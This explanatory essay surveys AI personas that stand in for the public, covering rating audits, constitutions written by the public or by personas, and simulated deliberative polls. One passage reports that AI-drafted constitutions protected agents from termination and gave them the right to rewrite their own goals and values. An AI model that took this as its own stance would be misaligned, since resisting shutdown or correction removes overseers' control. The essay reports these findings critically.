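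Testing a chatbot only with simulated users, though, can miss flattery that escalates over a longer conversation. When real people talked with chatbots, more flattery from either side predicted more from the other in the next turn. With simulated users, the chatbot instead became slightly less flattering when the user became more so.

### One model in every role

In PERSONA, GPT-4 helped to select plausible personas and controversial questions, then wrote the answers, adapted them to each persona and judged them. If it associates rural life with distrust of climate policy, it will add that distrust to a rural persona's answer and then reward the answer for containing it. No later step could reveal the mistake. A developer runs the same risk if it uses its own model both to write and to rate answers, or if it has personas draft a constitution, in which case the model's slant can enter the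 principles themselves.

The obvious remedy is to fill each role with a model from a different family, meaning a different developer. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot conversations, requires this of the simulated user, the judge and the model under test. Its main experiment does not fully meet the requirement, because one Gemini model from Google plays both the users and the judge, and Gemini models are also among the 17 under test. The researchers therefore repeated the judging with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which reduces the dependence on Gemini, but that model is also among the 17. With so many models under test, it is hard to find a capable judge from a family that is not among them.

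### Different models with shared biases

A judge from another model family helps only if it makes different errors. Suppose the second judge, without a persona, approves of the chatbot's original answer 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the first. With the same weight, its estimate of rural approval is 67.6%. The two judges' estimates are within 3 points of each other, but both are almost 30 points too high.

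If the second judge approved of the answer only half the time, its estimate would be 46%. The developer could then tell from the large difference between the judges that at least one of them was wrong. Swapping the judge can expose an error this way, but judges that agree can still both be wrong, and averaging their estimates doesn't remove a bias they share.

Most of the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, which came from five families, shared the tilt towards white raters. Models can also differ sharply, as Pew's two sets of twins did in their survey answers, so a developer should still try several. Castricato and colleagues counted the strong agreement between GPT-4 and other models as support for their method, but the models would also be likely to agree if they had learned the same stereotypes from similar text.

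### Personas tied to human data

Human data can reduce circularity, depending on which part of the simulation they determine. In the reward-factorization dataset, they determine only the profile, and GPT-4o still produces the rating. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) goes further and infers each persona from the person's earlier choices between answers. Like the method of He and colleagues, this gives the model evidence of what the person likes, so its ratings should depend less on its own views.

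If the extra data lower w from 0.6 to 0.3, simulated approval among rural drivers falls from 70% to 55%. That is an improvement, but the audit still wrongly shows majority approval. The modest results for dissenting raters suggest that this kind of failure is realistic.

Asking people whether their personas represent them well is not enough to show that they do. Fell had 12 people in Britain help design AI agents that would express their preferences about home energy use. Most came to feel that the agents represented them well. But when the participants and their agents separately answered the same new questions, agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike and more decisive than the people's. Fell argues that taking part in the design can itself make people trust an agent too much.

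### Held-out human ratings

The most direct check is to ask members of each group to rate some of the same answers, and to keep these ratings out of the prompts and the training data. A small sample can reveal a large error. For example, ratings from 50 randomly chosen rural drivers would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a 30-point overstatement. With larger samples, a team can also correct the simulated score by the average difference between human and simulated ratings, as in prediction-powered inference.

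That correction assumes that the human raters represent the group, which people recruited online often don't. Suppose that half of rural drivers are over 60 but only a fifth of the raters are, and that the personas overstate approval by 20 points among younger drivers and 40 among older ones. The average error in the rater pool is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40, or 24 points, so the correction would lower the score only from 70% to 46%. If the team weights each age group by its share of rural drivers, the error is 30 points and the corrected score is 40%.

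Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a more general version of this calculation. They train a statistical model to predict human ratings from the persona's rating, the characteristics of the rater and the text. They average its predictions over the target group, then add the weighted average of its errors on the real ratings:

Estimate = average prediction for target group + weighted average of (human rating − prediction).

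The weights correct for a rater pool with the wrong mix of people and for raters who skip sensitive content. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is still valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. In tests on partly artificial data built from PRISM and another set of human ratings, the combined method gave reliable confidence intervals, but persona ratings alone and unadjusted human ratings did not.

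The method still assumes that raters with the same recorded characteristics would give the same ratings in both populations. Like any weighting, it can't make up for a missing group.

A developer also has to collect new human ratings after training. Training changes the answers in ways that increase the judge's errors, so a correction measured beforehand is likely to be too small. For the original answer about the car ban, the correction was 30 points. If the model then learns to give the one-sided answer, the simulated score is 72%. Subtracting the old correction gives 42%, an apparent gain of 2 points, but real approval has fallen from 40% to 30%.

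### The score without a persona

The easiest safeguard is to have the judging model also rate every answer once with no persona, and to publish that score beside the others. In the example, it would be 90%, compared with 70% with rural personas. Readers could then see that the personas lowered the score by 20 points and that approval was already high without them.

We can't tell what rural drivers think from these two scores alone, because w is unknown. If w is 0, real approval is 70%. If w is 0.2, it is 65%, and if w is 0.6, it is 40%. Only human ratings can show which is right. A small difference between the two scores is just as ambiguous. The city personas' 88% is close to the model's own 90%, which could mean that city residents agree with the model or that the persona had almost no effect.

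The score without a persona isn't a neutral baseline either, since it tends to be closer to the judgements of white and college-educated people. But once human ratings are available, it shows whether personas improve on the bare model. Occhipinti and colleagues had to run the models without the Black persona to discover that it made the results worse.

Simple guesses are also useful baselines for simulated raters. In the study by He and colleagues, always predicting a rater's most frequent choice did about as well as the average simulation of that rater. This method needs a few past ratings from each person and no language model.

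## Drafting a model's constitution with a simulated assembly

Members of the public, or personas standing in for them, can write the principles that guide a chatbot's training instead of rating its answers. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a grader model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to write the preferred kind of answer. Because a model does the grading, a few dozen sentences of principles can shape a whole training run. In 2023, Anthropic employees chose the principles for its chatbot Claude, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

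### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, tried asking the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race, because its tools did not track it. The organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, which left out those who knew least about the technology. They added this filter because pilot runs without it had produced confused and off-topic contributions.

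Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training can't fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

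Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. It then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the shares of the groups that agree with it:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement scores 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees with it, however small that group is. The organisers chose the cut-off by matching the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, which was 95. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needs about 85% agreement in each to pass. "AI should not give advice" failed for lack of support. A statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare both failed because the groups disagreed with each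 other.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic seeks public help to govern AI models* (2023). The two shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

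### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. They did about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, especially disability.

People who chatted with both models noticed little difference. Huang and colleagues report a 22-point Elo gap in harmlessness, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. They call this gap only just significant. Anthropic's earlier account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), reported no significant difference.

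On a test based on the work of Santurkar and colleagues, the public constitution made the model's answers slightly less like those of Americans, lowering similarity scores by 2 to 3 points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often, as an instruction to be impartial would lead it to do. People's political views are thus a poor guide to how they want a chatbot to talk about politics. Personas that reproduce a population's views on the car ban might still write a very different constitution from the population's own.

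It is also unclear how closely either model followed its constitution, because the researchers had no direct measure. In one example, the model with the public constitution explained why the evidence shows that the moon landing was real, while the other refused to answer. Such examples suggest an effect but do not show how often it occurs. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts and later judged that this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Even if a simulated assembly wrote exactly the same constitution as a real one, it would still be unclear how closely a model trained on it followed it.

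### OpenAI's automated drafting

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later, larger step, in which public input led to proposed changes to the Model Spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They didn't read the Model Spec or vote on rules. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

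OpenAI tried two methods of turning these disagreements into new rules. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the text and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed a point about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed, but no researcher could read the responses of a much larger public.

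OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless presents collective alignment as a continuing investment. In this process a model helped with the drafting and people supplied the preferences, which in a simulated assembly would come from AI personas.

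### How a simulated assembly would work

A simulation could keep most of the steps of the Polis process. A team would build 1,000 personas that match the adult population and have each propose rules for the chatbot. After merging duplicates, the team would have every persona vote on every statement. With 275 statements, the personas would cast 275,000 votes, about seven times as many as the American participants cast. The team could also let personas from different opinion groups debate one another's objections before voting. The American participants had no such debate. A human or a model would then turn the highest-scoring statements into principles.

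The team could repeat the process with other example statements, another cut-off or another rule for merging duplicates. Huang and colleagues recommend testing how much such choices matter, but using a new group of 1,000 people for each test would be expensive.

The voting rule, however, is very sensitive to flattening. The next table uses invented figures for two opinion groups of equal size. The last column shows the score if every persona votes with its group's majority.

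| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All | GAC, people | GAC, flattened personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with both groups | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 0.77 | 1 |
| More popular with A | 100% | 60% | 80% | 0.60 | 1 |
| Narrow majority in both | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.30 | 1 |
| Rejected by B | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 0.29 | 0 |

At a cut-off of 0.723, a constitution written by people would include only the first statement, while one written by personas would include the first three. In effect, the required support falls from about 85% of each group to just over half. The score is meant to protect minorities within the public, and flattening removes much of that protection without changing the formula. If the team again stopped at 95 ideas, it might have no way to choose among hundreds of statements with a perfect score.

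A team could test how serious this would be fairly easily, because Huang and colleagues published the statements and anonymised votes from the American exercise. Personas could vote on the same 275 statements, and the team could compare their scores with the human ones. A close match might come partly from memory of the published data, and a poor match might partly reflect changes in attitudes to AI since 2023. Still, the comparison would concern rules for a chatbot, whereas most of the human benchmarks described so far concern politics or consumer choices.

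### Forty constitutions for a nation of AI agents

Few experiments seem to have had personas draft a constitution. Ricaud and Galushko (2026) write in *Can AI agents make law?* that research on debating models has mainly dealt with practical tasks and factual problems, and that recent reviews of AI in the justice system mention no empirical work on drafting a coherent fundamental legal document.

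Their own experiment closely resembles the assembly described above, but its personas wrote a constitution for a community of AI agents living in a virtual world, not rules for a chatbot that serves people. Each persona was a political type, such as a Libertarian or a Communitarian, so the group did not represent a population. The results therefore show how the procedure behaves, but not what principles a simulated public would give Claude or ChatGPT.

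In each of 40 sessions, one model played all the characters. Models from six families took part, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Every session had five debaters and a neutral Secretary, and half also included the Hegemon, an authoritarian meant to oppose the others. The debaters first proposed articles without seeing one another's. They then reacted to the anonymised pool of proposals and made their final arguments. The Secretary wrote a draft, and the debaters voted on every point. The sessions produced 627 clauses in total.

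About six of the eleven themes that the researchers identified appeared in all or most of the sessions, and almost no persona except the Hegemon voted against them. All 40 constitutions prohibited what the researchers call digital slavery, and nearly all protected agents from arbitrary termination. This agreement does not necessarily mean that the principles are sound, because the prompt told the personas to cover rights, red lines and protections for vulnerable groups. Ricaud and Galushko link much of what the constitutions share to that instruction and to existing human constitutions.

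Beyond this core, the result depended heavily on the model. Freedom of thought and expression for AI agents took up 50% of the clauses from Z-AI's model but 12% of those from GPT-OSS. Red lines and harm prevention took up 20% of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini but only around 8% of those from Mistral and Z-AI. Two human coders agreed on the themes of only 64 of 100 clauses, and Z-AI's model ran only four sessions, but a gap between 50% and 12% is hard to attribute to coding errors. This difference supports the earlier warning that a developer's model could pass its own slant on to a constitution drafted by its personas.

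Ricaud and Galushko suggest combining several models so that one can fill gaps left by another. Disagreements between the models would also help the team decide what to ask real people about, such as a principle that keeps coming up among one model family's personas but never among the others.

### Personas that gave up their roles

The Hegemon was supposed to resist the rest of the assembly. It voted against 94% of the clauses when Z-AI's model played it, but for every clause when Mistral or Elephant Alpha, a model whose developer is unknown, did. With those two models, its opening proposals were already as cooperative as everyone else's, so debate was not what made it agree. The Libertarian varied too, voting against 37% of the clauses in Gemini's sessions and none in Elephant's. A unanimous vote in such an assembly may only mean that the model is bad at playing someone who disagrees.

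The final texts were no different when the Hegemon was present, even in the families where it kept up its opposition. Each debater had one vote and the majority decided, so a single opponent could never block anything. Under the rule from the American exercise, 94% of the clauses from Z-AI's sessions with the Hegemon would have scored 0 if it had counted as an opinion group of its own. However realistic its dissenting personas are, a team also has to decide how much power to give them.

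The Global Digital Rights Expert always proposed first, by accident, because the software loaded the characters in alphabetical order of their file names. This character supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to an opening proposal, compared with around 15% for each of the other regular debaters. The researchers attribute this to the order, although the Expert was also the only regular debater with reference documents to consult. The Secretary also reported some votes wrongly. Shuffling the speakers and counting votes with an ordinary program would be easy fixes.

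The debate changed the emphasis of the text more than its content. Ricaud and Galushko had two other models draft constitutions for every session, once from the opening proposals alone and once from the debate. After the debate, the share of clauses on equality and non-discrimination rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, while the share on freedom of thought and expression fell from 20.5% to 18.4%. The debate did not make the clauses more original. A team with a limited budget might therefore get more from adding proposals than from adding rounds of argument.

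### What the assemblies left out

Only 13 of the 40 constitutions contained a provision about humans: 9 of the 20 from sessions where humans could enter the virtual world, and 4 of the 20 from sessions where they could not. Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mentioned humans. The prompt covered only the rights and obligations of AI agents, and the personas mostly kept to that.

A prompt for a chatbot's constitution would mention the user, so the same omission is unlikely. People the prompt doesn't mention, such as someone the user asks the chatbot to write about, could still be left out. The organiser could add them to the instructions, but would have to think of them first.

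The clauses were also thin on new problems that called for new thinking. Of the 49 clauses on agents modifying themselves, 41 made it a right, and some extended that right to an agent's own goals and values. None of the constitutions distinguished rewriting one's objectives from ordinary learning. Of the 86 clauses on ending an agent's existence, only 18 specified who may do it. Many required "due process" without naming anyone to conduct it. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the models recombine familiar legal ideas well but do not work out what the new situation changes. They regard such assemblies as assistants to human lawmakers.

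Most of the models were small or already dated when the experiment ran in April 2026, and stronger ones might write more complete clauses and stay in character. The Secretary also had little room for detail because everything had to fit into two to four articles. People write vague principles too, such as the one in the 2023 public constitution to choose the friendliest response.

### Where simulation fits in a public process

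*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024), a law professor's proposal for AI constitutions with democratic authority, offers a way to divide the work between people and personas. Abiri argues that a company's constitution lacks legitimacy, even if its principles are good, because no political community took part in making it. He would have the public in each jurisdiction write a constitution that developers of powerful models there must use in training. The process would have four stages: public education, public input, drafting by a small group, and ratification. Scholars of constitution-making compare this to an hourglass because participation is wide at the start and end and narrow in the middle.

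Simulation could help educate participants. The American exercise turned away people who didn't know about generative AI, and Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching where few people have used it. They also regret not showing participants examples of how a principle affects an answer. A team could prepare a short debate between personas about whether a chatbot should take a side on the car ban, then show how the chatbot would answer under each rule. The personas would not need to represent anyone accurately for this purpose, as long as their arguments were fair.

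Replacing people with personas at the input stage would defeat its purpose, which is to ask the public what it wants. Personas could still contribute example statements, especially from viewpoints that the organisers might miss, provided that real people vote on them and can see where they came from. The team should also keep these examples few, because several hundred could crowd out what people wrote themselves. In 2023, the organisers supplied 21 examples, which were few compared with the participants' statements, and Anthropic thought they were unlikely to have affected the outcome.

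Drafting is probably the stage best suited to simulation. Abiri assigns drafting to a small group of experts, policymakers and representatives of those affected, who work away from public pressure. The group starts with input that real people have already given. Models could help the group merge duplicates or compare wordings, as OpenAI's automated method did.

Personas could also look for cases in which principles conflict. Under the public constitution, a model should give information that reflects all sides of a situation and choose the response that least endorses misinformation. If a user repeats a false claim about electric cars and asks for arguments against the ban, the chatbot has to decide how much space to give that claim. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model in this position to a judge, who has to apply general rules to unforeseen situations. Huang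 and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. Personas with different outlooks could write hundreds of these cases, and the drafters could settle the important ones before the text went back to the public.

In ratification, a simulated vote can at most warn the drafters that a principle is likely to fail. Abiri suggests a referendum or approval by an elected body, both of which get their authority from real people being free to reject the text. Neither company's exercise included such a step. Huang and colleagues describe going from rewording the statements to training the model, and OpenAI made its final decisions internally. Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies voted on every point of the final draft, but the same model wrote the draft and cast all the votes.

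## Simulating a public deliberation

Personas can also discuss a question before they answer it. This process is modeled on the mini-public, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. A simulated version has to reproduce both the opinions people start with and how discussion changes them.

### What a mini-public adds to a poll

An ordinary poll records what people think now, even if they have hardly thought about the question. The deliberative poll, a kind of mini-public developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to show what they would think with more time and information. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, the organisers first poll a random sample. They then give the participants balanced materials, have them talk in small groups and let them question experts who disagree. Finally, they poll the participants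 again to see whether their views have changed.

South Korea used this method in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had stopped work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, when they were 28.8% complete, and after an outcry he referred the decision to a citizens' panel. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people and drew 500 from those willing to take part. The participants received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side had written a chapter. Experts checked the numbers, and the organisers reversed the order of the two chapters in half of the copies.

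After several weeks of reading and online lectures, 471 people met for three days. In each of four sessions, they heard from both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and asked each side their group's questions. Many still complained of too little time for discussion. In the final vote, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors, but 53.2% also wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. Moon resumed construction and kept to his policy of building no further reactors.

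Opinions can change a lot in such a process. In another South Korean deliberative poll, support for electing more members of parliament by proportional representation rose from 27% to 70%, according to Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform*. Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power increased significantly in a Japanese deliberative poll in 2012. But *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) cites a British case in which participants did not change their opinions. Personas are therefore realistic only if their opinions change about as much as people's would, and in the same direction.

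### The case for simulated deliberation

Mini-publics are slow and expensive, so most decisions are made without one. Rountree and Gastil propose using simulated deliberations to complement mini-publics, with people still making the decisions.

A demonstration of the idea uses GPT-4o to simulate a deliberation on mental health in American schools. The user asks the model for ten personas with different connections to the issue, then asks which groups are missing and has it revise the list. The user then supplies background information and has the model write the discussions of two small groups of personas. The groups list the values at stake, propose policies, and then weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each policy. The user reshuffles the groups between stages and, at the end, has each persona rank the options.

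In the discussion of values, a parent objects that only some families can afford private therapy, and a school counsellor describes students in crisis who wait weeks for an appointment. A student wants counsellors who understand her culture. A teacher asks who will see the records and whether parents always have a right to know. Rountree and Gastil concede that real conversations are much messier. Their example shows that a model can write a plausible discussion, but they leave open whether it can simulate how people reach a judgement.

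One suggested use is training facilitators, the people who guide discussions in a mini-public. A trainee could interrupt a simulated discussion at any point and see how the personas react. Afterwards, the personas could comment on whether the trainee was fair, and the trainee could try again with the same group. Several trainees could also start from the same discussion so that their results could be compared. An experienced facilitator could then point out what real people might have done differently.

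Simulated deliberation could also provide quick advice. Rountree and Gastil imagine a health official in New Zealand who prepares and tests the prompts before the next pandemic. When a new virus appears, the official adds the details and gets a simulated discussion of quarantine, travel and vaccination within minutes. A short summary then goes to the affected communities, who can respond within the first 72 hours, so the official still hears from real people before deciding.

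Another suggestion is that local governments that can't afford an advisory mini-public could use a simulation instead. This fits less well with the aim of complementing human deliberation. Unless the government also consults people in some other way, the personas would be its only evidence of what the public thinks, and the simulation would therefore be a substitute for human deliberation.

Rountree and Gastil caution that a model can misrepresent marginalised groups, invent facts, or lean towards what its user wants to hear, and that it might reveal personal data. They add that taking part in a real deliberation can increase people's knowledge and their trust in politics, which a discussion among personas cannot do. They want organisers to disclose the model, the prompts, the number of runs and how the results influenced the decision. The number of runs matters because an official could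 run ten simulations and publish only the most convenient one.

### Drift towards the model's own view

An early experiment gave reason to doubt that personas change their minds as people do. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas. The personas then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each one privately rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10, before the debate and after every round. Some debates included a third participant, told only that it was an American, to measure the model's default view.

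This third participant hardly moved, while the Republican and the Democrat both drifted towards it. On three of the four topics it started closer to the Democrat, so the Republican moved much further. The same drift appeared when the researchers left the third participant out, and when Republicans talked only with other Republicans, who became more moderate. In a comparable study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England, discussion among like-minded people made their views more polarised.

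To test whether the model's bias caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the bias but kept the same personas. They had a Republican persona answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on the 2,000 answers. When the personas debated again, they moved towards the model's new Republican bias. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Anyone who controls the model could therefore shift the conclusion of a simulated deliberation without changing the published profiles.

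### Discussion with and without other personas

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but Jang and colleagues used a similar procedure with six models in 2026. Each discussion had six Korean personas, three on each side of a policy question. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds, after reading everything said so far. The researchers asked the personas for their opinions separately and kept the answers out of the conversation.

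The discussions looked convincing. Depending on the model, 40 to 49% of the personas changed sides. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the GPT-6-sol transcripts. By their ratings, the share of contributions that responded to an earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the last. The personas also gave more reasons as the discussions went on.

The researchers then repeated the discussions with the same personas but let each one see only its own earlier contributions. In this "sealed monologue", no persona could persuade another. The next table shows how many of the six GPT-6-sol personas, on average, ended on the first side of each question. Every group had started with three on that side.

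| First side of the question | With discussion | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapting to climate change before changing energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy before recycling | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks before cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
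| Easier housing loans before reserved homes for families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between the two conditions was less than half a persona, even allowing for chance. Most of the shifts that looked like persuasion therefore didn't require other participants.

The other personas had some influence. Individual groups differed more between discussion and monologue than between two runs of the monologue, by about a third of a persona for GPT-6-sol. The effect was largest on penalties for environmental offences, the only question that had divided that model's personas in the survey. Such differences can cancel out in an average when groups move in opposite directions.

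The other personas caused little of the movement. Asking the question again without any speeches changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the groups close to an even split. A persona's own speeches seem to matter much more. The prompt did not state which side a persona had originally chosen, so the persona could argue for the other side in its first speech and then stick to that. When the researchers added one line stating the original choice, none of the GPT-6-sol personas switched, and at most 15% did in any other model, so how open-minded a simulated public seems can depend on a single line of the prompt.

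On six of seven questions, groups ended with similar mixes of opinion whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split. They usually ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey, which often differed from the Korean public's view. This resembles the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, but the groups did not always end at the answer the model gives without a persona. Without one, GPT-6-sol preferred adapting to climate change only 1% of the time, whereas nearly all the personas ended up preferring it. A model's own opinion may therefore not be enough to predict which side its personas will end on.

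A reader couldn't tell any of this from the transcripts. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored higher on respect and responsiveness than groups in which 47% did, and about the same on the quality of their reasons. The scores are also uncertain, because two of the researchers rated a sample of the speeches and agreed only slightly better than chance on how well speakers justified their positions.

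### The test against a real panel

The Shin-Kori poll made it possible to compare a simulated deliberation with a real one. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the records of people who had answered the first survey, choosing them to match the panel in sex, age and initial opinion. Each profile contained age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the person's opinion about the reactors. The personas answered the question, read a short summary of each side's arguments, answered again, and then discussed the issue in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

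| | At the start | After the information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

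Before any discussion, support ranged from 29% to 89% depending only on the model. Reading the arguments then made the personas less favourable in five of the six models, while the real panel became slightly more favourable. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, so a government that relied on any of them would have received the opposite of the real panel's recommendation.

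The personas did better at identifying which groups were more favourable. Where two groups of real people differed by more than 5 points at the start, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. In the policy surveys, they did no better than chance. The improvement may be because the profiles included political party. The percentages for each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

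The real panel's opinion looks stable in the table because the table leaves out undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. If we include them, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57% of the panel, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. The deliberation seems to have helped many undecided members make up their minds, and they seem to have split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. The later surveys are public only as totals, so we can't tell how many people switched sides.

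Jang and colleagues also tested whether it matters who makes an argument. Each persona read a statement against its current position, and the source given for the statement varied. GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides 93% of the time when the statement was presented as their own last contribution, 75% when no source was given, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, an argument attributed to another participant was less persuasive than the same argument with no source. The real panel didn't take this test, so the results don't show how far the personas differ from people, but they help explain why discussion added so little to the monologues.

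The models' memory of the poll may also have affected the simulation. The result was widely reported, and all six models could recall that the panel had recommended resuming construction. If they had simply repeated that recommendation, their personas would have ended on that side. The researchers nevertheless reran the simulation with an invented name for the reactors. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away. The summaries still mentioned Fukushima, a Korean earthquake and the original costs, so a model might have recognised the case.

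The personas read only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had a sourcebook, lectures and three days with experts. Richer profiles and materials might bring the final result closer to the panel's. But they wouldn't by themselves make the personas respond to one another, which is the part of a deliberation that a survey can't provide.

### Good manners and little disagreement

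The results could still be specific to South Korea or to questions with two answers. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, such as climate policy, healthcare and a new bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It covers 1,980 runs with five AI participants each. As a control, participants in a third of the runs only answered the survey twice. The models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of quality, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll.

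Flechtner also measured whether the participants came to share an understanding of the issue, even if they still disagreed about what to do. Each participant rated a list of considerations, such as whether drug prices are too high, and ranked several policies. For every pair of participants, the Deliberative Reason Index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are:

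DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |similarity of considerations − similarity of policy rankings|.

Suppose that two people's ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.8, but their rankings of the policies have a correlation of only 0.2. They see the issue similarly but want different policies. The gap between the correlations is 0.6, so their index is 1 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.2. If discussion changes the correlations to 0.6 and 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree equally about considerations and policies can also score 1, so a high score doesn't require agreement.

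In the human assemblies, the index rose by 0.099 on average. AI groups given detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained only 0.029 over the control. They did best on practical questions, with a gain of about 0.24 on the Fremantle bridge, and got worse on some ethical ones, such as a Swedish city's policy on begging. There were only 12 topics, so the results for any one of them are uncertain.

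The AI groups' opinions also started out about a third as diverse as the human groups'. This finding has limited relevance to simulated publics, because the AI participants in the main study had no personas. A smaller test of 60 discussions gave each participant the outlook of a cluster of real assembly members. Their starting opinions were more diverse than those of the human groups (27.7 versus 18.8), but discussion still didn't improve the index. The human participants' policy rankings had become more alike, whereas the personas' rankings hardly changed and only their views on the considerations converged. The test covered just three topics and two models, so it is weak evidence about personas in general, but it suggests that more initial disagreement isn't enough to make personas deliberate like people.

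Flechtner concludes that models can support human deliberation as tools, but that their contributions should not count as participants' reasoning. Flechtner lists Rountree and Gastil's proposal among those that assume models can reason as citizens do. That criticism applies to replacing an advisory mini-public, but less to training facilitators. The AI groups are polite, though, so trainees would get little practice with an angry participant unless the prompt specified one.

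### Simulated discussion as a source of arguments

These experiments leave most room for using personas to find arguments that people can then examine. An official preparing a mini-public on the car ban could have personas discuss it first and check whether they raise a concern that the briefing materials leave out. If the personas' majority view differs from the public's, this does no harm as long as nobody counts their votes. Ma and colleagues also suggest exploring arguments through simulation before involving real participants.

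Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol's personas gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first speech and 4.1 over the whole discussion. Reminding the personas of their side stopped them from changing it, but they still gave about as many reasons in total. In those groups, 85 to 87% of personas gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% in the groups where opinions moved. A team that only wants arguments can therefore assign each persona a side and ignore how many switch. It may not need a discussion either, since the reasons in the monologues scored at least as well on quality.

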